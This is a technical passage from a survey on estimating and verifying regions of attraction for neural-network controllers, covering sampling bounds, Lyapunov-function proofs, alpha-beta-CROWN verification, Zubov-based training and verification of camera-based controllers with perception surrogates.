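The bound also holds only for the distribution that produced the draws. Suppose an engineer samples initial states uniformly from a ball, but people using the robot always push it from the same side. If the rare failures are all on that side, the robot may fail far more often than once in a thousand pushes. If no state is more than ten times as likely in use as in the sample, the failure probability in use is below $10\varepsilon$.

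Points from a gradient search do not satisfy the conditions of the bound, because each state depends on the one before it and their distribution is unknown. A search might visit 13,809 states near two corners of a diamond and never enter the rest of the diamond. The 80,979 starts used by Xu and Tran do not satisfy the conditions either, because Xu and Tran placed later samples around earlier successes.

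Each gradient search starts from an independently chosen random state, so the bound applies to complete searches. If 20 searches find no failure, we can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 14% of starting states would lead the search to a failure.

It therefore makes sense to choose the set with the gradient search first, and then draw a new random sample from it. The sample must be new because the bound assumes that the set does not depend on the draws. For the cart with one pole, 13,809 rollouts of 200 steps need about 2.8 million camera images, more than twice as many as the illustrative search schedule for the pendulum.

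### Cunis's scenario method

Cunis uses random samples to choose the shape of the estimate as well as to check it. He starts from the sum of squared distances along an endless trajectory,

$$V_\infty(x)=\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\|x(k)\|^2 .$$

Where this sum is finite, it is a Lyapunov function, because each step removes the first term and so lowers the sum by the squared distance of the state the trajectory just left. A program can compute only the truncated sum $V_T$, which ends at step $T$. His test accepts an initial state if $V_T$ is below $c_T=(T+1)\,\tilde r^{\,2}$, where $\tilde r$ is again the radius of a small ball from which convergence is certain.

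To find $\tilde r$, Cunis chooses a number of steps $m$ and looks for a ball such that every trajectory that starts in it is closer to the equilibrium after $m, m+1, \dots, 2m-1$ steps than it was at the start. Any longer time splits into blocks of these lengths, so the distance falls over every block. For linear systems with a saturation or a similar nonlinearity, he bounds the distance after each of these numbers of steps by an increasing function of the initial distance $r$. He then takes the largest $r$ at which all these bounds are slightly below $r$.

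The rest of the method is an example of *scenario optimisation*, which replaces a condition on all states with the same condition on randomly drawn ones:

1. Draw $N_1$ accepted and $N_1$ rejected initial states.
2. Fit a polynomial $v$ so that it is close to $V_T$ on the accepted states and not much below $c_T$ on the rejected ones.
3. Draw $N_2$ new rejected states and find the lowest value $c$ that $v$ takes on them.
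4. Return the set of states with $v(x)<c$.

The third step lowers the level until the estimate excludes every new rejected state. Cunis shows that the estimate then contains less than a share $\varepsilon$ of all rejected states, with confidence $1-\beta$, if

$$N_2\ \ge\ \frac{e}{e-1}\cdot\frac{\ln(1/\beta)}{\varepsilon}.$$

For $\varepsilon=0.001$ and $\beta=10^{-6}$, this requires 21,856 draws. The factor $e/(e-1)\approx1.58$ makes the condition stricter than necessary. The polynomial is already fixed when the new draws begin, so the formula with $(1-\varepsilon)^N$ applies here too, and 13,809 draws are enough.

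Here $\varepsilon$ means something different from what it meant in the previous bound. It limits the share of rejected states that lie inside the estimate, whereas an engineer wants to know what share of the estimate is bad states. If rejected states fill 90% of the sampled region and the estimate fills 10%, up to $9\varepsilon$ of the estimate may be bad. Cunis describes his aim in terms of the share an engineer wants, but his theorem bounds only the share of rejected states inside the estimate.

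He tests the method on an unstable linear system with two state variables, a linear controller and an input limited to the range from −1 to 1. With $m=5$ he obtains $\tilde r\approx1.505$, and he sets $T=25$ and fits polynomials of degree four. He computes each estimate several times and checks it on 10,000 further states. The table gives averages over the repetitions, except in the fourth column:

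| $N_2$ | Guaranteed $\varepsilon$ | Wrongly included | Worst repetition | Wrongly left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 10.9% | 0.40% | 1.68% | 4.7% |
| 500 | 4.4% | 0.19% | 0.48% | 3.9% |
| 1,000 | 2.2% | 0.09% | 0.31% | 4.5% |
| 2,000 | 1.1% | 0.04% | 0.13% | 4.4% |

The actual errors are well below the guarantee. More samples reduce the share of states the estimate wrongly includes, but not the share it wrongly leaves out, because a polynomial of degree four can only approximate the true shape.

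In another example, he controls the same system by MPC and stops the controller's optimisation after 25 steps of projected gradient descent. Raising the polynomials' degree from two to eight reduces the share of states wrongly left out from 11.9% to 1.6%. The share wrongly included stays at or below 0.04% on average. Both examples estimate two-dimensional sets, so they do not test how well the fitting works with many variables. A general polynomial of degree four has 15 coefficients in two variables, 210 in six and about 42 billion in a thousand.

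The sampling bound does not depend on the polynomial, so one could apply it to the simpler sets of a gradient search. The quantity $\|C\xi\|_p$ replaces $v$, and its smallest value on the new rejected states becomes the radius $r$. If a gradient search finds a failure closer to the equilibrium, one can shrink $r$ further without weakening the guarantee, because a smaller set cannot contain more rejected states. The random draws bound the share of rejected states inside the set, and the gradient search looks for rare failures that the draws missed.

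This combination still needs $\tilde r$, which may be hard to obtain or very small for a neural-network controller. If $\tilde r=0.01$ and the squared distances along a rollout add up to 50, the test accepts the initial state only after 500,000 steps. Checking directly whether the rollout enters the small ball would take far fewer steps. A camera controller that leaves the rod wobbling around upright has no such ball, so random draws can bound only its probability of failing the finite-horizon test.

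## Lyapunov proofs and the use of gradient search within them

With a Lyapunov function, one can prove that endless trajectories converge by checking a single time step. Let $x^+$ be the state one step after $x$, and let

$$S=\{x : V(x)<\rho\}$$

be a bounded sublevel set of a Lyapunov function $V$. Suppose that every state in $S$ satisfies

$$V(x^+)\le(1-\kappa)\,V(x)$$

for some fixed $\kappa$ between 0 and 1. No trajectory can then leave $S$, and after $t$ steps $V$ is below $(1-\kappa)^t\rho$, which tends to zero, so $S$ is an inner estimate of the ROA.

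For the squaring loop $x(t+1)=x(t)^2$, such a proof can cover almost the whole ROA. With $V=x^2$, the next value is $V(x^+)=x^4=x^2\,V(x)$, so the inequality holds wherever $x^2\le1-\kappa$. For $\kappa=0.01$, the proof covers all states with $|x|$ up to about $0.995$.

A valid proof needs $V$ to fall along trajectories and to have its minimum at the equilibrium, and the set it certifies has to be one that trajectories cannot leave. Detailleur, Ducard and Onder (2025), in *Improved Sum-of-Squares Stability Verification of Neural-Network-Based Controllers*, give an example where $V$ falls although the loop is unstable, using $x^+=2x$ and $V=\tfrac15(x^2-4)^2$. This $V$ is never negative, and it falls at every step that starts within 0.5 of the equilibrium, except at the equilibrium itself. A step from 0.5 to 1, for instance, lowers it from 2.81 to 1.8. $V$ has a local peak at zero, so here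 a falling $V$ means that the state is moving away from the equilibrium.

The difficulty lies in checking the inequality for infinitely many states when the closed loop contains a neural network.

### Replacing each unit with a pair of lines

Yin and colleagues bound each activation function between two straight lines through the origin. Let $v$ be a unit's input and $w$ its output. If the unit computes $w=\tanh(v)$ and its input stays between $-\bar v$ and $\bar v$, then $w$ lies between $av$ and $v$, where $a=\tanh(\bar v)/\bar v$. One inequality expresses both bounds:

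$$(w-av)(v-w)\ge0.$$

The region between the lines is a *local sector*. For $\bar v=0.1$ the lower slope $a$ is 0.997, so the two lines almost coincide. The value of $a$ falls to 0.76 for $\bar v=1$ and to 0.33 for $\bar v=3$.

The method then looks for an ellipsoid. It takes $V(x)=x^\top Px$ with an unknown matrix $P$, gives each unit an unknown multiplier $\lambda_i\ge0$, and requires

$$V(x^+)-V(x)+\sum_i\lambda_i\,(w_i-a_iv_i)(v_i-w_i)<0$$

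for all nonzero combinations of a state and unit outputs, including combinations that the network never produces. For the outputs it does produce, every term of the sum is zero or positive, so $V$ must fall. If the machine's equations are linear, the left-hand side is quadratic in the state and the outputs, and its coefficients depend linearly on $P$ and the multipliers. Finding them is a *semidefinite program*, an optimisation over matrices for which reliable solvers exist. A further condition keeps the ellipsoid $x^\top Px\le1$ inside the region where the assumed limits on the first layer's inputs hold.

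The sector bound recovers the full ROA for the one-state system $x^+=1.5x+u$ with the single-unit policy $u=-\tanh(x)$. Inside the sector, $\tanh(x)=sx$ for some slope $s$ between $a$ and 1, so $x^+=(1.5-s)x$. The distance from zero shrinks at every step if $a>0.5$, which holds for $\bar v$ up to 1.915, exactly the edge of the true ROA.

The policy can also be written with two identical units, $u=-2\tanh(x)+\tanh(x)$. The sectors apply to each unit separately, so the proof must cover the impossible case in which one unit has slope $a$ and the other slope 1. That requires $a>0.75$, which shrinks the provable range to at most 1.03 even though the policy has not changed.

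Deeper layers add to the conservatism. If 32 units each output at most 0.1 in magnitude and feed the next unit with weights of 0.5, that unit's input can reach 1.6 in the worst case, and the lower slope of its sector drops to 0.58. Allowing larger inputs in the first layer permits a larger ellipsoid but loosens every sector, which may leave no solution. *Controller Design for Bilinear Neural Feedback Loops* (2025) uses similar constraints to design controllers, with the same conservatism.

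The computation grows with the network because each unit adds a row to the matrix and a multiplier to the unknowns. With two state variables, the matrix in the basic version of the condition has 66 rows for a network of 64 units and would have 1,026 for one of 1,024 units. Standard solvers repeatedly factorise matrices of this size, and the work per factorisation grows with the cube of the number of rows, so each factorisation would take almost 4,000 times as long for the larger network.

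The looseness has the advantage that one proof can cover a whole family of machines, whereas a rollout tests only one. Yin and colleagues do this by using the same kind of constraint to describe time delays and unmodelled parts of the machine.

### Sum-of-squares, mixed-integer and satisfiability solvers

Sum-of-squares programming also leads to semidefinite programs, but it can describe some networks exactly. It proves that a polynomial is never negative by writing it as a sum of squares, as in $x^2-2xy+2y^2=(x-y)^2+y^2$. A ReLU unit with input $v$ and output $y$ fits this framework because three polynomial conditions define it completely:

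$$y\ge0,\qquad y\ge v,\qquad y\,(y-v)=0.$$

Detailleur and colleagues improve how such methods enlarge their estimates. In earlier versions, the engineer chose a region in advance, searched for a function that decreases along trajectories throughout it, and then looked for the largest sublevel set inside. If that set was too small, the engineer had no systematic way to choose a better region. The new algorithm starts from a small ellipse that is safe for the linearised closed loop. It then alternates between enlarging the set with its shape fixed and changing the shape, and each new set contains the previous one.

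The algorithm was tested on a machine with two state variables, controlled by a ReLU network with two layers of five units that had been trained to imitate model predictive control. It stopped after seven iterations. The proved set was smaller than the region in which the model predictive controller could operate, but it included some states outside that region.

Even this small problem is large for the solver, because the polynomials involve about 30 variables: the state, the units' outputs and the action at two successive steps. A general polynomial of degree six in 30 variables has almost two million coefficients, and Detailleur and colleagues used only some of the terms. The method also requires the machine's equations to be polynomial, although the paper adds smooth substitutes for two common activation functions and extends the method to recurrent networks.

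Two other kinds of solver avoid polynomials. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, compare their limits:

| Solver | How it checks the condition | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Sum-of-squares | writes the margin as a sum of squares | polynomial equations, rapid growth with the number of variables |
| Mixed-integer | gives each ReLU unit a yes-or-no variable (active or inactive) and searches the combinations | needs a piecewise linear approximation of the machine |
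| Satisfiability | looks for a state that violates the condition, and proves the condition if none can exist | slow on complicated formulas, so mostly simple controllers |

Satisfiability solvers such as dReal accept sines and exponentials directly, but they perform poorly when the policy, the machine's equations and the Lyapunov function are nested in one formula.

### Bounding a whole box at once

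The verifier α,β-CROWN, first used to check image classifiers, exploits the network's layered structure. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains how to apply it to control. The program takes a function $F$ built from simple operations and tries to prove that $F(x)>0$ for every $x$ in a box. It replaces each nonlinear operation with a line below it and a line above it, then combines these into one linear lower bound for $F$. Because the bound is linear, its minimum over the box is easy to compute, and if that minimum is positive, the proof is complete.

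The tutorial illustrates its notation with the unit $\mathrm{ReLU}(2x-1)$. Suppose the task is to prove that

$$F(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(2x-1)-x+0.6$$

is positive for $0\le x\le1$. The true minimum is 0.1, at $x=0.5$. Bounding each term separately gives only $0-1+0.6=-0.4$, because it combines the lowest output of the unit with the highest $x$, and the two never occur together.

A linear bound keeps track of $x$. The unit's input $v=2x-1$ runs from −1 to 1, and on this interval $\mathrm{ReLU}(v)\ge\alpha v$ for any slope $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. Therefore

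$$F(x)\ge\alpha(2x-1)-x+0.6.$$

With $\alpha=0$ or $\alpha=1$ the minimum of the right-hand side is again −0.4. With $\alpha=\tfrac12$ the $x$ terms cancel and the bound is 0.1, which proves the claim. The α in the program's name refers to this choice of slopes, which the program optimises.

The program can also divide the box, a procedure called *branch-and-bound*. For $x\le0.5$ the unit outputs zero, so $F=0.6-x$. For $x\ge0.5$ the unit passes its input through, so $F=x-0.4$. $F$ is linear on each half, with a minimum of 0.1. The β refers to extra variables that improve the bounds when the program splits on whether individual units are active.

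For a deep network, the program works backwards from the output, like backpropagation, and takes about as long, but the linear bounds it computes hold over the whole box. If the resulting bound is too loose, the program splits the box in two, often along the variable that contributes most to the looseness, and tries again on each half. A graphics card can process tens of thousands of boxes at once.

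The number of boxes limits this approach. Halving every side of a box five times gives about a thousand smaller boxes in two dimensions, a billion in six and $10^{18}$ in twelve. Branch-and-bound does not need to split large boxes where the bounds suffice, but states near the equilibrium usually need very small ones, because $V$ and its decrease both approach zero there.

The verifier usually starts with a gradient search, PGD, because a single counterexample ends the attempt within seconds, and it searches again inside the smaller boxes. If time runs out before it finds a counterexample or completes the proof, the verifier returns "unknown".

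### PGD during training, proof afterwards

Yang and colleagues train a policy and a Lyapunov function together, using PGD to find the mistakes. They build $V$ so that it is zero at the equilibrium and positive elsewhere whatever its weights, which leaves only the decrease to check. The search takes place in a box $B$, and the estimate is the part of the sublevel set inside it. Let

$$F(x)=V(x^+)-(1-\kappa)V(x),$$

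which is positive where $V$ does not fall fast enough, and let $H(x)$ measure how far the next state lies outside $B$. The *violation* is

$$\ell(x)=\max\Big\{0,\ \min\big(\max\{0,F(x)\}+c_0H(x),\ \rho-V(x)\big)\Big\},$$

where $c_0$ is a positive weight. It is positive only if $x$ lies in the estimate and either $V$ falls too slowly or the next state leaves the box.

Each round of training has three steps:

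1. PGD lowers $V$ along the edge of the box to find its smallest value there. A multiple of this value becomes $\rho$.
2. PGD raises $\ell$ from many random states in the box, and the program stores the resulting states.
3. The program adjusts the weights of the policy and of $V$ to reduce $\ell$ on all stored states. Further terms in the training objective enlarge the region and keep the weights small, which makes the networks easier to verify.

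This is *counterexample-guided* training. Earlier versions called a slow solver in every round to find the counterexamples. Yang and colleagues run α,β-CROWN only after training, using bisection to find the largest $\rho$ that it can verify.

A missed counterexample does less harm here than in Havens and colleagues' search. If PGD misses a violation during training, the verifier later finds it or fails to complete the proof, and the engineer loses time.

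| | Rollout search | Search within a Lyapunov proof |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity to raise | squared distance after $T$ steps | violation of the decrease after one step |
| What it requires | a simulator | the machine's equations and a candidate $V$ |
| What a found state refutes | the set, for the given $T$ and $\delta$ | the pair of $V$ and $\rho$ |
| Effect of a missed state | possible over-estimate | failed or unfinished verification |

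A violation need not be a failure. Consider the linear loop

$$x_1^+=0.5x_1+2x_2,\qquad x_2^+=0.5x_2,$$

from which every initial state converges. With $V=x_1^2+x_2^2$, the state $(0,1)$ is a counterexample because its successor $(2,\,0.5)$ has $V=4.25$. With $V=x_1^2+8x_2^2$, the same step lowers $V$ from 8 to 6, and this function falls from every state except zero. The loop was stable all along, and only the first candidate was wrong.

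The one-step objective also avoids the vanishing and exploding gradients of long rollouts, since its gradient passes through the machine and the policy only once. More importantly, a verifier can bound this objective. Bounding $L_T$ for $T=200$ would mean chaining 200 copies of the closed loop. If each copy widened the bounds by 10%, the final bounds would be about 190 million times too wide.

### Using more of the box

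Earlier methods required $V$ to decrease everywhere in the box, then took the largest sublevel set that fit inside it. Yang and colleagues instead use the verifier to show that, from every state in the box that is also in the sublevel set, $V$ decreases and the next state stays in the box.

Their example is the loop $x^+=0.9x$ on the square $[-1,1]^2$, with $V=x_1^2+x_2^2$. The old method certifies the unit disc, while the new one certifies the whole square, which has 27% more area. In six dimensions, a cube has about 12 times the volume of the ball inside it.

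For a planar quadrotor, a drone that moves in a vertical plane, the old condition was impossible to meet. PGD kept finding counterexamples during training, because the box included states that lay outside the provable region. With the new condition, the verification times for the trained controllers were:

| System and measurements | Variables in the proof | Hidden layers of the policy | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
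| Pendulum, full state | 2 | 8, 8, 8, 8 | 33 s |
| Vehicle following a path, full state | 2 | 8, 8, 8, 8 | 39 s |
| Pendulum, angle only | 4 | 8, 8, 8 | 94 s |
| Planar quadrotor, full state | 6 | 8, 8 | 1.1 hours |
| Planar quadrotor, lidar | 8 | 8, 8 | 8.9 hours |

With partial measurements, a second network acts as the observer, and its estimation error becomes part of the closed loop. The certified region therefore contains pairs of a true state and an initial error, which doubles the number of variables. For the pendulum with only its angle measured, Yang and colleagues limited the motor's torque to a third of gravity's peak torque, so the motor can hold the rod still only up to 19 degrees from upright.

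The lidar quadrotor has to stay at a constant height. Its sensor measures the distance to the ground along six rays. These distances depend on the cosine of the tilt and are capped at 5 metres, so sum-of-squares methods cannot handle them. The box for this proof extends only 0.1 metres above and below the target height. Yang and colleagues consider eight dimensions still moderate and name images and point clouds as goals for later work.

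Yang and colleagues also found a coding error in the verification step of a 2023 method by Wu and colleagues. For a six-variable aircraft model, the verification was meant to leave out only a small zone around the equilibrium, where every variable is below 0.1 in absolute value. The code instead left out every state in which at least one variable was below 0.1, a much larger part of the box. After Wu and colleagues corrected the code, Yang and colleagues could not successfully train a controller for this system with it.

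### Zubov's function

A sublevel set of a badly shaped Lyapunov function may cover only a small part of the ROA. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, train $V$ towards a function whose shape reveals the whole ROA. It goes back to the mathematician Vladimir Zubov and, for a system in continuous time, can take the form

$$W(x)=\tanh\Big(a\int_0^\infty\|x(t)\|^p\,dt\Big),$$

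where $x(t)$ is the trajectory that starts at $x$, and $a$ and $p$ are positive constants. The integral plays the same role as the endless sum in the method of Cunis. States from which it is finite have $W<1$, and where it is infinite, $W$ equals 1. Under Zubov's conditions, the ROA is exactly the set where $W<1$.

The cubic system with one variable, $x'=-(1-x^2)x$, has an exact solution. With $a=1$ and $p=2$, the integral is $-\tfrac12\ln(1-x^2)$ inside the ROA, so

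$$W(x)=\frac{x^2}{2-x^2}.$$

$W$ is 0 at the equilibrium and reaches 1 at $x=\pm1$, the edge of the ROA. The set where $W\le0.9$ extends to 0.973, and the set where $W\le0.99$ extends to 0.997.

No such formula exists for most systems, so Li and colleagues train a network to approximate $W$. They avoid simulating each trajectory until it converges. The program simulates a short stretch, often about 50 steps of a thousandth of a second, and uses the network's own value at the end in place of the remaining integral. It also penalises the network for violating the differential equation that $W$ satisfies:

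$$\nabla W(x)\cdot f(x)=-a\,(1-W(x)^2)\,\|x\|^p,$$

where $x'=f(x)$ is the closed loop.

### Two stages of training

The first stage needs training states on both sides of the ROA's edge, but random sampling rarely produces them when there are many variables. For the cart-pole, the region that Li and colleagues eventually found fills less than 1% of the training box. They therefore use PGD to move one batch of states into the current estimate, where $V$ is below a level close to 1, and another batch towards $V=1$. The network learns how to bring the machine back from states inside the estimate, and the states outside are used to find where the region might still grow.

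The training box also grows. The program occasionally simulates trajectories from inside the estimate and enlarges the box to contain every one that converges. It then adds a margin, because trajectories that move straight towards the equilibrium would never enlarge the box alone. The cart-pole's box began at 0.4 in every variable and ended between 3.6 and 13.2.

In the second stage, PGD searches for states at which $V$ does not fall, and training removes these violations while keeping the overall shape of $V$ roughly fixed. On the cart-pole, the first stage alone produced controllers whose sampled trajectories all converged, but PGD found violations in every run. The second stage alone produced no controller that passed any test, and neither did training with random samples in place of the PGD batches.

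Li and colleagues report regions 5 to 150,000 times larger than earlier ones. The average volumes show which systems these figures come from, and also include some smaller gains:

| System | State variables | Best earlier region | New region | Ratio | Check of the new region |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double integrator (a mass pushed along a line) | 2 | 130 | 303 | 2.3 | proof |
| Path following, looser steering limit | 2 | 24 | 122 | 5 | proof |
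| Pendulum, strong motor | 2 | 488 | 2,947 | 6 | proof |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 0.93 | 306 | 330 | proof |
| Planar aircraft | 6 | 50 | 19,100 | 380 | PGD search |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | 45 | 6.6 million | 150,000 | PGD search |
| Quadrotor in three dimensions | 12 | none | 1.2 billion | – | sampled trajectories |

The region with the largest ratio therefore has no proof. It has passed only a search for violations and a sample of rollouts, so it may be an over-estimate, like the balls of Havens and colleagues.

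Much of that ratio comes from the size of the box. Yang and colleagues' box for the planar quadrotor has a volume of about 2,700, so no method confined to it could have certified a larger region. The new box reaches tilts of 12 radians, nearly two full turns. In six dimensions, stretching every direction by a factor of only about 7.3 also increases the volume 150,000-fold. The earlier methods trained different policies and worked in discrete time, so the ratios compare whole training procedures rather than how tightly each method estimates the ROA of a given policy.

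For the twelve-variable quadrotor, longer PGD runs often still found violations after training, but more than a million sampled trajectories all converged. If the samples were independent, the bound from the previous section implies that the failure probability is below about three in a million, with 95% confidence, for initial states drawn in the same way.

### Faster proofs with a gap in the middle

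In continuous time, the verifier has to bound $\nabla V(x)\cdot f(x)$, the rate at which $V$ changes. This expression multiplies the derivatives of the Lyapunov network by the closed-loop dynamics, which contain the controller network, and products are hard to bound with linear functions. Li and colleagues added tighter linear bounds for the derivatives of common activation functions. They also let the verifier adjust the levels of $V$ during the proof. If it finds a counterexample near the edge of the region, it moves the edge slightly and continues, and the boxes it has already checked remain valid, whereas bisection would repeat the whole proof for each new level.

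The reported speed-up over dReal is 40 to 10,000 times. It was largest for the Van der Pol oscillator, a standard two-variable test system, where the time fell from about 11 hours to 4 seconds. It was smallest for path following, at about 40 times under the tighter steering limit and 30 under the looser one. The cart-pole proof took 21 hours, and dReal returned no answer for it.

For the planar quadrotor, the verifier took 58 hours to prove a much weaker claim. It checked only a thin band around the level $V=0.2$, which showed that trajectories cannot leave the set inside the band, but not that they converge to the equilibrium.

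Even the complete proofs leave out a small zone around the equilibrium. The trained $V$ is not exactly zero at the equilibrium, so some violations near it are unavoidable. The proof shows that every trajectory enters a sublevel set $V\le c_1$ and stays in it, but not that it converges to the equilibrium. The zone takes up less than 0.1% of each proved region, but the regions are so large that it can still matter in practice. For the pendulum with the weaker motor, it has the same area as a disc of radius 0.23, which would correspond to a lean of 13 degrees.

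### Closing the gap and allowing for disturbances

Serry, Fitzsimmons and Liu (2026), in *Safe and Robust Domains of Attraction for Discrete-Time Systems*, combine two Lyapunov functions to remove this gap. They start with a small ellipsoid around the equilibrium where conventional analysis proves convergence, and use the verifier to enlarge it. A trained network provides the second function, which covers the region further out. The verifier checks that this function decreases along trajectories until they reach the ellipsoid, where the first proof applies.

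Their proofs also cover disturbances and limits on the state. The conditions must hold for every permitted disturbance at every step, so the verifier treats the disturbances as extra coordinates of the box it divides. During training, the program tries only random disturbance sequences, which may miss the worst one. As in the work of Yang and colleagues, such a miss can cause the proof to fail but cannot make the verifier accept a false proof. The Lyapunov functions are small networks with two hidden layers of 20 or 30 units.

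A simple inequality shows how a disturbance limits the result. Suppose it can add at most $\nu$ to $V$ in each step:

$$V(x^+)\le(1-\kappa)V(x)+\nu.$$

A state with $V\le\rho$ then leads to $V(x^+)\le\rho-\kappa\rho+\nu$, which is at most $\rho$ if $\nu\le\kappa\rho$. Trajectories stay in the set, but a persistent disturbance can keep them away from the equilibrium. The 2026 tutorial by Li and colleagues gives a theorem of this kind in a form that α,β-CROWN can check.

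### Policies trained without a Lyapunov function

Yang et al. and Li et al. train the policy and $V$ together, so the policy can change wherever a proof is difficult. Havens et al. study policies trained by reinforcement learning alone. The verifier does not depend on how the networks were trained, so an engineer can freeze an existing policy and train only $V$, but any steep or erratic behaviour of the policy then stays in the closed loop and loosens the bounds.

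The bounds that α,β-CROWN computes are differentiable, so training can improve them directly. According to the tutorial by Li and colleagues, this made a planar quadrotor's controller five times faster to verify than one trained only on counterexamples. Size is also an obstacle to verifying existing policies. The policies that Yang and colleagues certified have 16 to 32 hidden units, far fewer than a typical network from deep reinforcement learning.

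Before such a proof, a few seconds of rollout search can rule out sublevel sets on which the verifier might otherwise spend hours. If the search finds a state $x_0$ from which the closed loop never converges, every valid sublevel set of a candidate $V$ must have a level $\rho$ no higher than $V(x_0)$.

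## Proofs for controllers that act on images

A rollout needs only one image at a time, but a verifier such as α,β-CROWN has to bound every image that the policy could receive from a box of states. The verifier computes these bounds one operation at a time, so it needs a formula for how the camera turns a state into an image, and real scenes have no such formula.

Researchers replace the camera with a *perception surrogate*, a function $g(x,z)$ that produces an image from the state $x$. The *latent* $z$ accounts for whatever else changes the image, such as the lighting. The closed loop becomes

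$$x(t+1)=f\big(x(t),\,K(g(x(t),z(t)))\big),$$

and the verifier can divide the states and latents into boxes, much as it does for a policy that measures the state directly. It never has to divide the range of individual pixels.

A proof for this loop covers the real machine only as far as the surrogate matches the camera. Ma, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees*, give a condition under which safety carries over. Let $h(x,\omega)$ be the real image in state $x$ under conditions $\omega$. They assume that

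$$\sup_{x,\omega}\ \inf_z\ \|h(x,\omega)-g(x,z)\|\le\epsilon,$$

which means that for every real image, some latent gives a surrogate image within about $\epsilon$ of it. The verifier then widens each surrogate image by $\epsilon$. The widened set contains every real image, so the bounds on the action and the next state hold for the real machine too, and the argument repeats at every step.

Ma and colleagues give no value of $\epsilon$ for their surrogates. Testing could not confirm one, because the requirement applies to all states and conditions, including ones that were never photographed. The usual evidence is the average error on held-out images, which can be low even when the surrogate fails to reproduce important failures. If a policy responds wrongly to real images in a narrow range of angles and the surrogate produces slightly different pixels there, the surrogate loop may recover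 where the real one fails. In that case, the proof would cover initial states from which the real system falls.

### Four kinds of surrogate

| Surrogate | Input | Output for one state | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative adversarial network (GAN) | state and random noise | a different image for each noise value | a range of noise values matches no known range of conditions |
| Geometric image model | state and cut-out pictures of the objects | one image, by formula | the scene must separate into objects that move in simple ways |
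| Deterministic world model | state | one image | no variation in lighting or weather |
| Stochastic world model with physical latents | state and quantities such as the sun's height | a different image for each value of those quantities | covers only the conditions that its designers included |

The geometric approach stays closest to an ordinary formula. Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025), in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, cut a scene into objects and move each one as the state dictates. For a single object with picture $Y$ in front of a background $Y_0$, each pixel of the image is

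$$\alpha Y+(1-\alpha)Y_0,$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of the pixel that the object covers. Suppose a black rod (0) covers 20% of a pixel on a white background (1) at 40 degrees and 60% at 45 degrees. The pixel darkens from 0.8 to 0.4 as the rod turns. The program bounds each pixel by linear functions of the angle, which preserves the information that many pixels change together.

Estornell and colleagues tested policies for a pendulum, a cart-pole and a two-link arm called Acrobot on colour images of up to 100 by 100 pixels. At the largest size, bounding the images took 4.3 seconds for the pendulum, 17.3 for the cart-pole and 26.2 for Acrobot. The resulting bounds on future states remained useful for several time steps but loosened over time. They also tended to be looser for larger images, which may be partly because each image size had its own policy. *Abstract Rendering* (2025) bounds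 the pixels of more realistic scenes, made of many coloured blobs called Gaussian splats, for a range of camera positions. These bounds are looser when the depth order of the blobs is uncertain.

A GAN learns to generate images by training on examples. One network generates images, and another learns to distinguish them from real ones. The noise input lets the GAN produce varied images, but the verifier has to allow for every noise value, including those that produce images that a camera would not produce.

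Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, remove the noise. Their surrogate turns the state into a single grayscale image of 96 by 96 pixels. They train it to match the real image most closely at pixels that would change the policy's action if covered, and they penalize it when the policy acts differently on the two images. For a car that has to climb a hill, this penalty cut the average error in the action from 0.248 to 0.018, while the error in the image rose slightly. A surrogate trained this way suits only the policy it was trained with.

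With the same verifier, a GAN gave bounds on the safety margin that were 1.9 to 69 times wider than those from a deterministic surrogate. Part of the surrogate's gain comes from a stronger assumption, that each state produces only one image. Havens and colleagues also assume this static scene.

Geng and colleagues then divided each set of initial states into cells and tried to decide for each cell whether a property holds or fails throughout it. They allowed 400 seconds on an ordinary processor for two state variables and 800 for four:

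| System | Property over 20 time steps | Share left undecided | Deviation of surrogate from real loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hill-climbing car | reaches the hilltop | 1.0% | 0.07% |
| Pendulum | angle drops to 0.15 radians or less at some step | 4.3% | 0.08% |
| Cart-pole | pole's angle never exceeds 12 degrees | 8.2% | 0.80% |
| Braking car | never collides, and ends within 3.5 metres of the car ahead | 55.6% | 4.45% |

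The last column gives the average difference between the states of the two loops, as a share of each variable's range. On average, bounding the images and the policy caused 67% to 78% of the looseness, and the equations of motion caused the rest. For the cart-pole, dividing the cells along whichever variable most changed the policy's later actions helped. Halving them along every variable instead left 21.9% undecided. The camera does not show the cart's velocity, which determines where the cart will be in the next image.

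### Emergency braking, cell by cell

Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, verify a car that must stop before it hits an obstacle. The state is the car's distance to the obstacle (up to 60 metres) and its speed (up to 30 metres per second). A perception network estimates the distance from a camera image of 32 by 32 pixels. A second network uses this estimate and the true speed to set the brakes 20 times a second. The car has 238 steps, or 11.9 seconds, to stop.

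They divide the initial states into 10,000 cells, each 0.6 metres by 0.3 metres per second, and apply up to four kinds of analysis to each cell:

1. *Falsification* simulates 5,000 random combinations of an initial state and latents, followed by more targeted samples. A single confirmed collision marks the whole cell as falsified, even if some of its states are safe.
2. *Forward analysis* bounds the images, actions and next states step by step until the car must have stopped. If the bounds are too loose, the program adjusts the lines that bound each operation and divides the cell further.
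3. *Symbolic analysis* treats several steps as one function. Step-by-step boxes combine the shortest possible distance with the highest possible speed, even if the two never occur together, and this avoids some of that looseness.
4. *Backward analysis* works out from which states the car could still hit the obstacle. If the forward bounds at some intermediate step do not overlap with those states, the cell is safe.

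An earlier verifier by Cai, Fan and Bak had left 38% of the grayscale version undecided. Akinwande and colleagues used the same GAN as the surrogate and decided every cell:

| Images and surrogate | Verifier | Verified safe | Falsified | Unresolved | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grayscale, GAN | Cai and colleagues | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| Grayscale, GAN | Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
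| Colour, stochastic world model | Akinwande and colleagues | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

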